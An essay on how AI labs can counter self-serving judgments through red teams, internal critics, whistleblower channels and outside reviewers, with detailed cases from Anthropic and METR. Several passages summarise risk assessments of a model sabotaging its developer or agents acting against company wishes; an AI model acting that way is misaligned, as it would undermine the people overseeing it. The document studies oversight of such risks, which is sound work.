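Two tests of a technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses had disappointing results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave working analysts a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. Analysts trained in the technique were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues, although they were better at judging which information was useful. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by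 61%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not. The trained analysts skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed.

These trials tested a worksheet that people fill in about their own reasoning, so they don't show that a separate team of critics would fail too. Still, an official, sensible and widely taught technique can fail to make people more accurate. Averaging people's judgments would probably help less inside a company, where colleagues tend to err in the same direction.

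A red team can also succeed completely and change nothing. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million, to test new ideas about fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He expected the Americans to intercept electronic messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He then attacked first with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American warships, including an aircraft carrier.

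The organizers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They also restricted the enemy side, telling Van Riper to leave some weapons exposed and not to fire at certain aircraft. Van Riper stopped giving orders and later complained that the organizers had arranged an American victory. The command conceded in its final report that the restrictions had eventually left the outcome scripted.

The organizers had a fair reason to restart the exercise, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part and stopping after a few days would have taught them nothing about the later stages. The restart became a problem only when someone treated the eventual victory as evidence for the new ideas. The organizers could have separated the test of those ideas from the training by recording the first result as final and describing everything afterwards as practice. An AI lab faces the same choice when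 a red team defeats its safety argument in the first week and the lab narrows the question so that work can continue.

### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic has a standing group of this kind, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, its leader describes it as a "second line of defense" behind the staff who test models and build safeguards. Company policy at the time required feedback from internal teams on each report about a model's capabilities or safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, received this feedback and made the final decisions. The team also does its own safety research, so its members know the subject well.

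The team's most fully documented review was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions that the model might take on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The report came out in October 2025 together with the internal team's review, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and one by METR, an outside nonprofit.

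According to Anthropic (2025), the internal reviewers could read everything that the company removed from the public version, and the company asked them whether the removals were appropriate. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says that the reviewers had all the information the authors had, checked the facts, and reanalyzed many of the results themselves.

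They agreed with the authors about the level of risk, but disagreed with some of the authors' framing and doubted parts of the argument and the evidence. This is useful because readers can see that the critics accepted the conclusion without being persuaded by all of the support for it. It also shows why a red team should give separate verdicts on the answer and on the reasoning. A single "we agree" would have hidden the weak points, which could matter a great deal for the next model even if they were harmless for this one.

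Bowman and colleagues finished their main draft on August 20 and revised it with both groups of reviewers over the next two months. Those edits mostly clarified the description of the existing situation and did not add safeguards. The whole exercise led to larger changes outside the text. Bowman and colleagues say it led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might occur. It also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor and a more faithful record of how it reaches its answers.

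These were changes in what the company did, so the exercise reached the third level of effect. How much the internal team contributed is unclear, because the report attributes the changes to the drafting and both reviews together. Staff may not think to ask about things they believe they already understand, and at least one discovery came from outside the company. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes the report's admission that a misunderstanding among staff about an aspect of training became clear only when METR asked about it.

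The review could not have affected the release of Opus 4, which had been on sale since May. Anthropic had also decided that the model was below the capability level at which its policy would require such a report. The company described the exercise as a pilot. Nobody yet knew what would happen if the internal team rejected a report on which a launch depended.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews of their report but did not accept every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the differences. They published before resolving them because the subject was timely and the open questions were difficult. An appendix lists possible improvements.

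That was probably the right decision. If a company waits for everyone to agree, the reviewers come under pressure to give way, and readers then learn nothing from the agreement. Publishing the criticism beside the report lets readers judge for themselves, but it can leave objections unresolved. The report could have included a short answer to each serious concern, even the rejected ones, so that a later reviewer could check whether the company was right to reject them.

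The team's endorsement is stronger evidence if the team would usually refuse to endorse an unsound report. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks a risk report is as likely to be sound as unsound, and that the team would endorse 95% of sound reports. If it would also endorse 60% of unsound ones, its approval raises the chance that this report is sound from 50% to only 61%. If it would endorse just 10% of unsound ones, the chance rises to 90%. The reviewers work for Anthropic and share its general interest in a favorable answer, so outsiders can't assume that the team would reject most unsound reports. A lab could estimate how often its red team endorses unsound reports by occasionally giving it one with a serious error planted in it. It could also publish how many drafts the team has sent back.

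Anthropic has continued the practice. METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. For a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic again gave the team the passages it removed from the public report. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Showing the internal critique to an outside reviewer helps because managers then can't quietly tone it down.

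Speed is the main obstacle to using such a team for an actual release decision. The Opus 4 report took about six months and required conversations with hundreds of people, mostly to find out who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. Bowman expects later reports to go faster because they can build on that work. A lab that releases a new model every few months would still have to start the red team during training, on the parts of the argument that don't depend on the final test results.

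## Protecting and rewarding people who disagree

Managers can't appoint sincere dissenters the way they appoint a devil's advocate. They can only make it easier for people who disagree to speak up and to stay. Many organizations try to do this with reporting channels and rules against retaliation, and some governments pay people who come forward. Most of the evidence on these measures concerns misconduct, where an investigator can eventually find out who was right. Interest-driven belief more often leads to a dispute in which nobody has broken a rule and one person thinks the risk is larger than others do.

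### What dissent costs

An engineer who objects to the June release may annoy the people who set their pay, while most of the benefit of a better decision goes to strangers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In a later version of the study, in 82% of cases where an employee exposed a fraud under their own name, the employee lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Someone who only thinks a forecast is too optimistic has a weaker claim to protection than someone who reports a crime.

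A superior's manner can strongly affect whether people speak up, even when no job is at stake. In a 2014 experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some of them to speak up and discouraged the others, then made a planned mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% challenged it, compared with 30% of the discouraged ones. The experiment had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it can't show whether encouragement helped or discouragement hurt. The students also had no reason to want the surgeon to be right, unlike a product team judging its own plan.

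Dissenters who keep quiet can still be useful later if they stay, but many leave. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 safety staff doubt that its models are safe enough to release. Each year half of the doubters quit, and the lab replaces them with people who share the majority view. After two years only five doubters remain, and support for the releases in staff surveys would have risen from 80% to 95% without anyone changing their mind.

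### Designing a channel

A company that wants to hear from its doubters has to decide who will receive their concerns. For suspected misconduct, the recipient needs the power to investigate and should not report to anyone the complaint might name. For a disagreement about risk, the recipient needs the power to change the decision. For the June release, that person is the executive who will approve it, and a board member should also receive a copy of the concern in case the executive has already decided.

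Anonymity makes speaking up safer, but it also makes the concern easier to ignore. The recipient can't invite an anonymous engineer to the meeting about the release, and people who actually disagree seem to affect a group's thinking partly because colleagues can see that they mean it. In a team of six, the technical details may reveal who wrote the message anyway. An outside reporting service that passes questions and answers both ways solves part of the problem. The company could let people begin anonymously and give their names later if the first reply persuades them that it is safe.

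Deadlines matter more for objections to a judgment than for reports of misconduct, because an investigation into a faked test can continue after the launch, while an objection to the launch is of little use by then. A workable rule would require the executive to answer every serious objection in writing within ten working days, and would bar the company from releasing the model while an answer is overdue. The executive could still reject the objection. Without some such rule, the easiest way to deal with an unwelcome objection is to delay the reply until after the launch.

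Managers more often punish dissent with a poor review, a smaller bonus or exclusion from a meeting than by openly firing someone, and they may sincerely believe that each decision was justified. That belief may itself be interest-driven, since colleagues who cause delays can easily come to seem less competent. Investigating individual cases will miss most of this retaliation. Instead, someone outside the department could compare the pay, ratings and promotions of people who had objected with those of similar colleagues once a year. With only a handful of dissenters, the comparison won't prove anything about any one person, but a consistent gap over several years would be hard to explain away.

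The company also has to decide whether to reward dissent or only tolerate it. The evidence on this question is much better for reports of misconduct than for disagreement.

### Paying people to report misconduct

Employees exposed more of the frauds in the 2007 study than any other group listed in its summary:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
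| Auditors | 14% |
| Media | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% |

Auditors and the commission had a formal duty to look for problems, but employees were better placed to see them. The figures cover only discovered frauds, so they don't measure how often employees notice a fraud and say nothing.

Money appears to encourage employees to report fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government bring a *qui tam* suit and keep part of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, Dyck and colleagues found that employees had revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. But Dyck and colleagues also found reputation to be a generally weak incentive, except for journalists in large cases. Business Ethics (2010)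 quotes their conclusion that employees otherwise "seem to lose from whistle blowing".

Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for reporting fraud against the government increased detection without increasing frivolous suits, which executives often worry about. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, a 2021 study by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, found that stronger financial incentives led to more whistleblower suits over such fraud. The share that the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement also rose, which suggests that the extra cases had some merit. The Securities and Exchange Commission has run a similar program since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million.

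Whistleblower reward programs pay only after a court or regulator has established that somebody broke the law, so a person with a weak case has little to gain from filing it. A company would find it hard to copy this filter for disagreements.

### Paying people to disagree with a judgment

One outcome rarely settles who was right in a dispute about risk. Suppose a tester correctly puts the chance that a safeguard will fail at 10%, while the rest of the team puts it at 1%. Nine times out of ten, the safeguard will hold and the team will look better, with a Brier score of 0.0001 against the tester's 0.01 (lower is better). The tester comes out ahead only over a long series of such cases, and only slightly, with an average of 0.090 against the team's 0.098. A company that gives a bonus to whoever turned out to be right will therefore usually reward the people who were too confident.

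Rewarding every objection would be worse. If promotion depends on having disagreed, ambitious people will find something to disagree with, and their colleagues will learn to see objections as attempts to get ahead. Insincere objections are harder to deal with than a devil's advocate's, because the objector hasn't said they are playing a role.

The better option is to judge the objection before anyone knows the outcome. Someone outside the team can ask whether it was specific, whether it was new to the decision-maker, and whether it led to a worthwhile check. A tester who finds that nobody tried a filter in other languages deserves credit even if the filter then works in all of them. The American Foreign Service Association, the professional body of US diplomats, has given awards for constructive dissent since the 1960s, and diplomats can win without having changed the policy. Because the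 association, not the State Department, gives the awards, diplomats don't need to please their managers to win, but an award also can't make up for a lost promotion.

None of these designs has evidence comparable to that from the fraud studies. A lab that adopts one should treat it as an experiment and track how many objections people raise, how many lead to a check, and what happens to the objectors' careers.

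### Two government channels for disagreement

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American diplomats can use it to send policy disagreements directly to senior officials in Washington. The department's rules forbid reprisals and make the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State, responsible for replying. The staff is supposed to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally to send a substantive answer within 30 to 60. The rules specify who receives a concern, who answers it, and by when, which are three of the choices a company also faces.

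The best-known messages have rarely changed decisions. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged military strikes against the Syrian government, and the Obama administration kept its policy. In January 2017, about 1,000 signed a memo against President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary replied that they should "get with the program" or leave. Diplomats considering another memo had now heard publicly that dissent was unwelcome, although the rule against reprisals presumably still applied.

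The clearest case of a warning about facts came from the American embassy in Kabul. Twenty-three staff members sent a message in July 2021 warning that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left, and asking for a faster evacuation. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said that he had read the message and that the department was already doing some of what they asked for. Kabul fell about a month later. The message clearly reached senior officials, but it is hard to tell whether it changed the timing of the evacuation, because they may have been about to act anyway.

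Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because the famous messages are mostly ones that leaked or preceded a disaster. A memo that quietly persuaded the Secretary would have attracted less attention.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more elaborate procedure, in which an employee who thinks the agency has made a wrong technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that did not make the original decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest someone to sit on the panel. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Unlike a suggestion box, this gives the dissenter a hearing before people with the technical knowledge to judge the argument.

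Hearing a dissenter's case doesn't guarantee that the decision will change. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its license allowed for. A review panel disagreed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. This doesn't show that the process was a sham, since dissenters can be wrong. But if a process for dissent never changed any decision, staff would reasonably conclude that it existed to absorb complaints. An organization can guard against this by publishing each year how many objections it received, how many led to a new analysis, and how many changed a decision, as long as it doesn't set a target for any of these numbers.

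### Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance

Anthropic's main published channel covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released an updated version to staff in February 2026 and to the public on March 24. An analysis by AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes the earlier published version. The main provisions are:

| Provision | What Anthropic offers | Possible weakness |
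|---|---|---|
| Subject | Reports of suspected breaches of the scaling policy | Other misconduct falls under separate policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote |
| Who may report | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators | Outsiders may be unsure whether the protections cover them |
| Anonymity | Reports through NAVEX, an outside service | Technical details can identify the author |
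| Recipient | The Responsible Scaling Officer | This executive also runs the policy |
| Retaliation | A rule against it | Subtle retaliation is hard to prove |
| Added in 2026 | More reporting channels, and a way to ask informally about a possible breach | An informal question may leave no record |

The October 2024 version of the scaling policy dealt with the conflict in the fourth row by requiring a way to send complaints about the officer to the board. The informal pathway is a sensible addition because an engineer often doesn't know whether a shortened test breaks the policy, and may be unwilling to accuse anyone to find out.

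The channel is limited more by what it covers than by its procedure. An employee who thinks a risk report underestimates the danger has no breach to report if the authors followed the required steps. The February rewrite of the scaling policy made this limitation more important because it left fewer rules to break, which makes better protection for people who report breaches less useful. Breaking the old commitment to pause would have been a reportable breach, but missing one of the new non-binding goals may not count as noncompliance.

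Anthropic could fill the gap with a second channel for disagreements about risk, modeled on the nuclear regulator's. The internal stress-testing team already reviews the company's risk reports, but an engineer outside that team may know something the reviewers don't.

### California's law and OpenAI's old exit agreements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees legal protection that a company can't remove by rewriting its own policies. It covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. Their employer may not punish them for reporting that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority,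 a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps the employee, since the company controls most of the records.

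The act suits a whistleblower who has found a hidden danger better than an analyst who puts the chance of serious misuse at 4% when the company puts it at 1%. The analyst may have trouble showing that this difference amounts to a specific and substantial danger. The act may not cover an engineer on a product team who happens to find a problem, because assessing risk isn't part of their job. It also offers no financial reward.

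Legal protection of this kind is partly a response to OpenAI's history. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned (summarized in Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the terms. But a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

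The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how uneven these protections are. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on governance and accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four failed. The institute told DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to establish and publicize a whistleblower policy.

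Meta's written policy was reasonably good, but the institute found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. This result is the most instructive because reading the policy alone would not have revealed the problem. The index used evidence only up to June 3, so its grades don't reflect what happened at the labs that autumn.

### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

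Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

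A company's belief that it is the safest may be interest-driven, because it gives the company a reason to keep going however large the risk, and that reason suits its business. The belief could still be true. Coxon told Axios of having seen no case of Anthropic compromising safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead the company to skip steps later.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any equity would have vested, which makes a financial motive for the warning less likely. Pay schedules like this can also discourage dissent, because an employee with a large payment due in eight weeks has a strong reason to wait, and perhaps to decide in the meantime that things aren't so bad. Monthly vesting from the first month would remove that cliff, but not the employee's larger interest in the company's share price.

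Huamani (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about the resignation. But two Anthropic team leaders responded publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger agreed that staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees were more concerned. Anthropic evidently tolerates some very uncomfortable public statements. But these statements were about the general danger, so they don't show how the company would treat someone who publicly opposed a particular release.

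David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that the company's practice of fixing problems after they appear "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. This doesn't address Robinson's argument, because a company can improve after every failure and still suffer larger ones.

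OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information and gone outside its procedures. The Wall Street Journal reported that the alleged recipient of the information was an outside AI safety organization. On October 8 the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

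Neither outsiders nor the remaining staff can tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, some of which could help criminals, but a researcher who isn't sure what they may share will share much less than the rules allow. SB 53 doesn't list outside safety organizations among the people to whom an employee can safely report. A lab could reduce the uncertainty by naming the outside bodies that staff may talk to, describing what they may share, and having someone independent of management review any dismissal of a person who had recently raised a concern.

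### Whether dissenters should stay

In October Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter urging researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio argues that safety work there isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. Bengio also describes once playing down the dangers of AI: "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". On this view, people who stay may be reasoning in a similar way.

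One objection to Bengio's advice is that the practices in this section, like internal critics and red teams, need people who disagree. If the doubters follow his advice, the labs will approve the same models with fewer objections. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests suggests that insiders can also affect decisions, since someone had to run those tests and report the results honestly.

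How much is lost when a dissenter leaves depends largely on whether they could still change anything. Losing a safety researcher whose objections regularly lead to new tests would be serious, but one whose managers thank them and change nothing may mainly be lending the company credibility. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". If that is true of a researcher, they give up less influence by leaving.

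People who leave can also continue the work elsewhere. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, the nonprofit that reviews labs' risk reports. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public won't support restraint while it can't see what happens inside the companies. A former insider knows which questions to ask them. But METR can use that knowledge only if the labs give it access, and it still needs people inside who will answer frankly. Bengio's own alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. It is looking for staff, so the advice to leave isn't free of interest either.

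Employees can easily convince themselves to stay because staying preserves their salary and share of the company, or to leave because leaving can bring relief and public approval. An employee who is unsure could privately write down now what would show that staying is no longer useful, give a dated copy to a friend outside the company, and reread it in six months. For example, they might resolve to leave if they raise three serious objections and none leads to a new test, a changed plan or a reasoned answer.

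## Outside reviewers: who picks them, who pays them and what they may publish

An outside reviewer is a person or body from outside an organization that checks specific claims the organization has made. Unlike an engineer who may risk their career by objecting to a release, the reviewer has no career there to lose. But the company often chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and decides what the public may read, so a reviewer who hopes to be invited back also has an interest in what the review finds. Whether outside review works depends largely on these terms.

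### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where private auditors measure pollution at industrial plants and report it to the state regulator. The plants used to hire and pay these auditors. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable. Auditors frequently charged less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests they often didn't take any.

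The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits and compared the readings.
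- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, their reports were much more accurate, and they falsely passed fewer plants. The plants then polluted less. The researchers measured this pollution themselves about six months after the last audit, so the result doesn't depend on the auditors' reports. Few of the practices against interest-driven belief have such good evidence of better results, the fourth level.

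The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat visits, because every plant in the new system got all three together. The bonus came a year later, but its effect is also hard to isolate because the auditors had by then had a year to get used to the repeat visits. An organization that copies only the central fund can't be sure of getting the same result.

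In a second part of the experiment, the researchers increased government inspections at some plants from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the plants did not pollute significantly less. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty. A lab that counts the reviews it commissions could similarly fail to notice that they aren't changing what it does.

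### Honest reviewers and the choice of judge

Many of Gujarat's auditors were probably making numbers up, which is fraud rather than interest-driven belief. Reviewers who are trying to be honest can also lean toward their clients. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting problems. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another firm that did business with it. The client was imaginary, so the auditors had no fee to protect. The same tendency appeared in the psychological experts who gave higher risk scores when they thought they were working for the prosecution.

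Paying reviewers from a neutral fund should reduce bias, because they then have no client to favor. But the company can still get a favorable answer if it picks the reviewer, by choosing someone who already agrees with it.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, measured how the choice of arbitrator affected about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers. An arbitrator decides these disputes instead of a court. The industry's regulator draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side can strike some names from it. Arbitrators one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded customers 14 percentage points less of what they had asked for, or $33,600 less in the median case. Industry-friendly arbitrators were also 50% more likely than consumer-friendly ones to get the case.

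Brokerage firms and their customers had the same right to strike arbitrators' names, but only the firms knew how to use it. Firms go through arbitration often and reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, while a customer may go through it only once.

Arbitrators earn a fee only when the parties pick them, so they also have a reason to become friendlier to the firms. Egan and colleagues built a model of this competition and fitted it to their data. They estimate that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000, and that 40% of the difference arises because the whole pool has shifted toward the industry. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay lowers awards by $45,000, because arbitrators then gain more from being picked. These figures are less certain than those taken directly from the disputes, since nobody can observe what an arbitrator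 would have awarded with no future cases in mind.

A similar shift among AI evaluators could happen without any lab asking for it, and it would be hard to notice. If all of them softened their reports a little in the hope of more work, each report would still look reasonable beside the others.

### The survey of 16 employees

A May 2026 review by METR shows in unusual detail what an outsider can find. It covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research, where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company's main reason was that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the tests designed to measure this had become too easy for the model, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

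The most important question on the form was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

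Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer from the rest, and Anthropic contacted them again. The company reported that these five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

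METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It classed the problem as minor and had no reason to think that the follow-ups had involved strong pressure in this case, though it had seen only summaries of them.

Following up with only one side can distort a survey even without any pressure. Suppose eight of 16 people think a model meets a threshold and eight think it doesn't, but two in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The count is still eight to eight. If the company wants a no and contacts only the eight who said yes, it will correct two mistakes and leave the two among the no answers. The count becomes six yes to ten no. Everyone has behaved honestly, but the company has moved the result toward the answer it wanted. It could avoid this by contacting all 16 people, or a random selection from both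 sides.

The wording of the survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately in any case, because its own randomized trials found that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them at work.

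METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. METR said Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, without arguing for this, and had focused on whether a model could fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but found the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the public's having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without such evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

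Anthropic didn't have the evidence from months of public use when it released the model in February. METR's agreement therefore supports the claim that the risk was low, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for saying so at the time. A company that reports only that its reviewer agreed would leave out whether its original grounds were good enough, which matters most for its next release.

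METR recommended larger surveys, neutral wording, and either letting respondents enter any percentage or offering an option such as "below 1%". It also published a second version of its review to account for two corrections it expected from Anthropic. Anthropic was to clarify that one person had never directly answered the question, and to describe the improvements to the model's tools as "modest". These corrections make the report more accurate but do not change any decision. METR had started work on March 6, about a month after the model's release, and sent Anthropic its finished reviews on April 27.

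### What reviewers may publish

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review and to remove sensitive information from it, but did neither. An unused veto can still matter, because readers don't know whether the reviewer softened the text to avoid it. METR's criticism was blunt, which suggests that METR didn't soften much. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed it.

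The terms have varied across METR's reviews. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4, METR received the unredacted report, internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. But it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and it wrote that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). Here too, METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It published separate reviews of the original report and a revised draft, so readers could see what had changed.

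For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' wishes. It tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. This kind of assessment is a useful addition to reviews that only check a company's own argument, because those may miss a danger that the company never thought of. Covering four companies at once also makes it harder for any one of them to present its own practices as normal.

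The companies' control over publication differed as well:

| METR's work | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research at Anthropic, May 2026 | Veto the review or remove sensitive information | Anthropic did neither |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, with no editorial control | METR noted any missing information that mattered to its conclusions |
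| High-stakes misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto the review or remove any part of it | Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Remove non-public information, while METR could say that it had | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review was light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, because the reviewers had begun under older terms.

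On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members, and the company can't veto their conclusions.

The first results appeared three weeks later. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers learn METR's conclusions and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR. Its independence therefore matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

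The same access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

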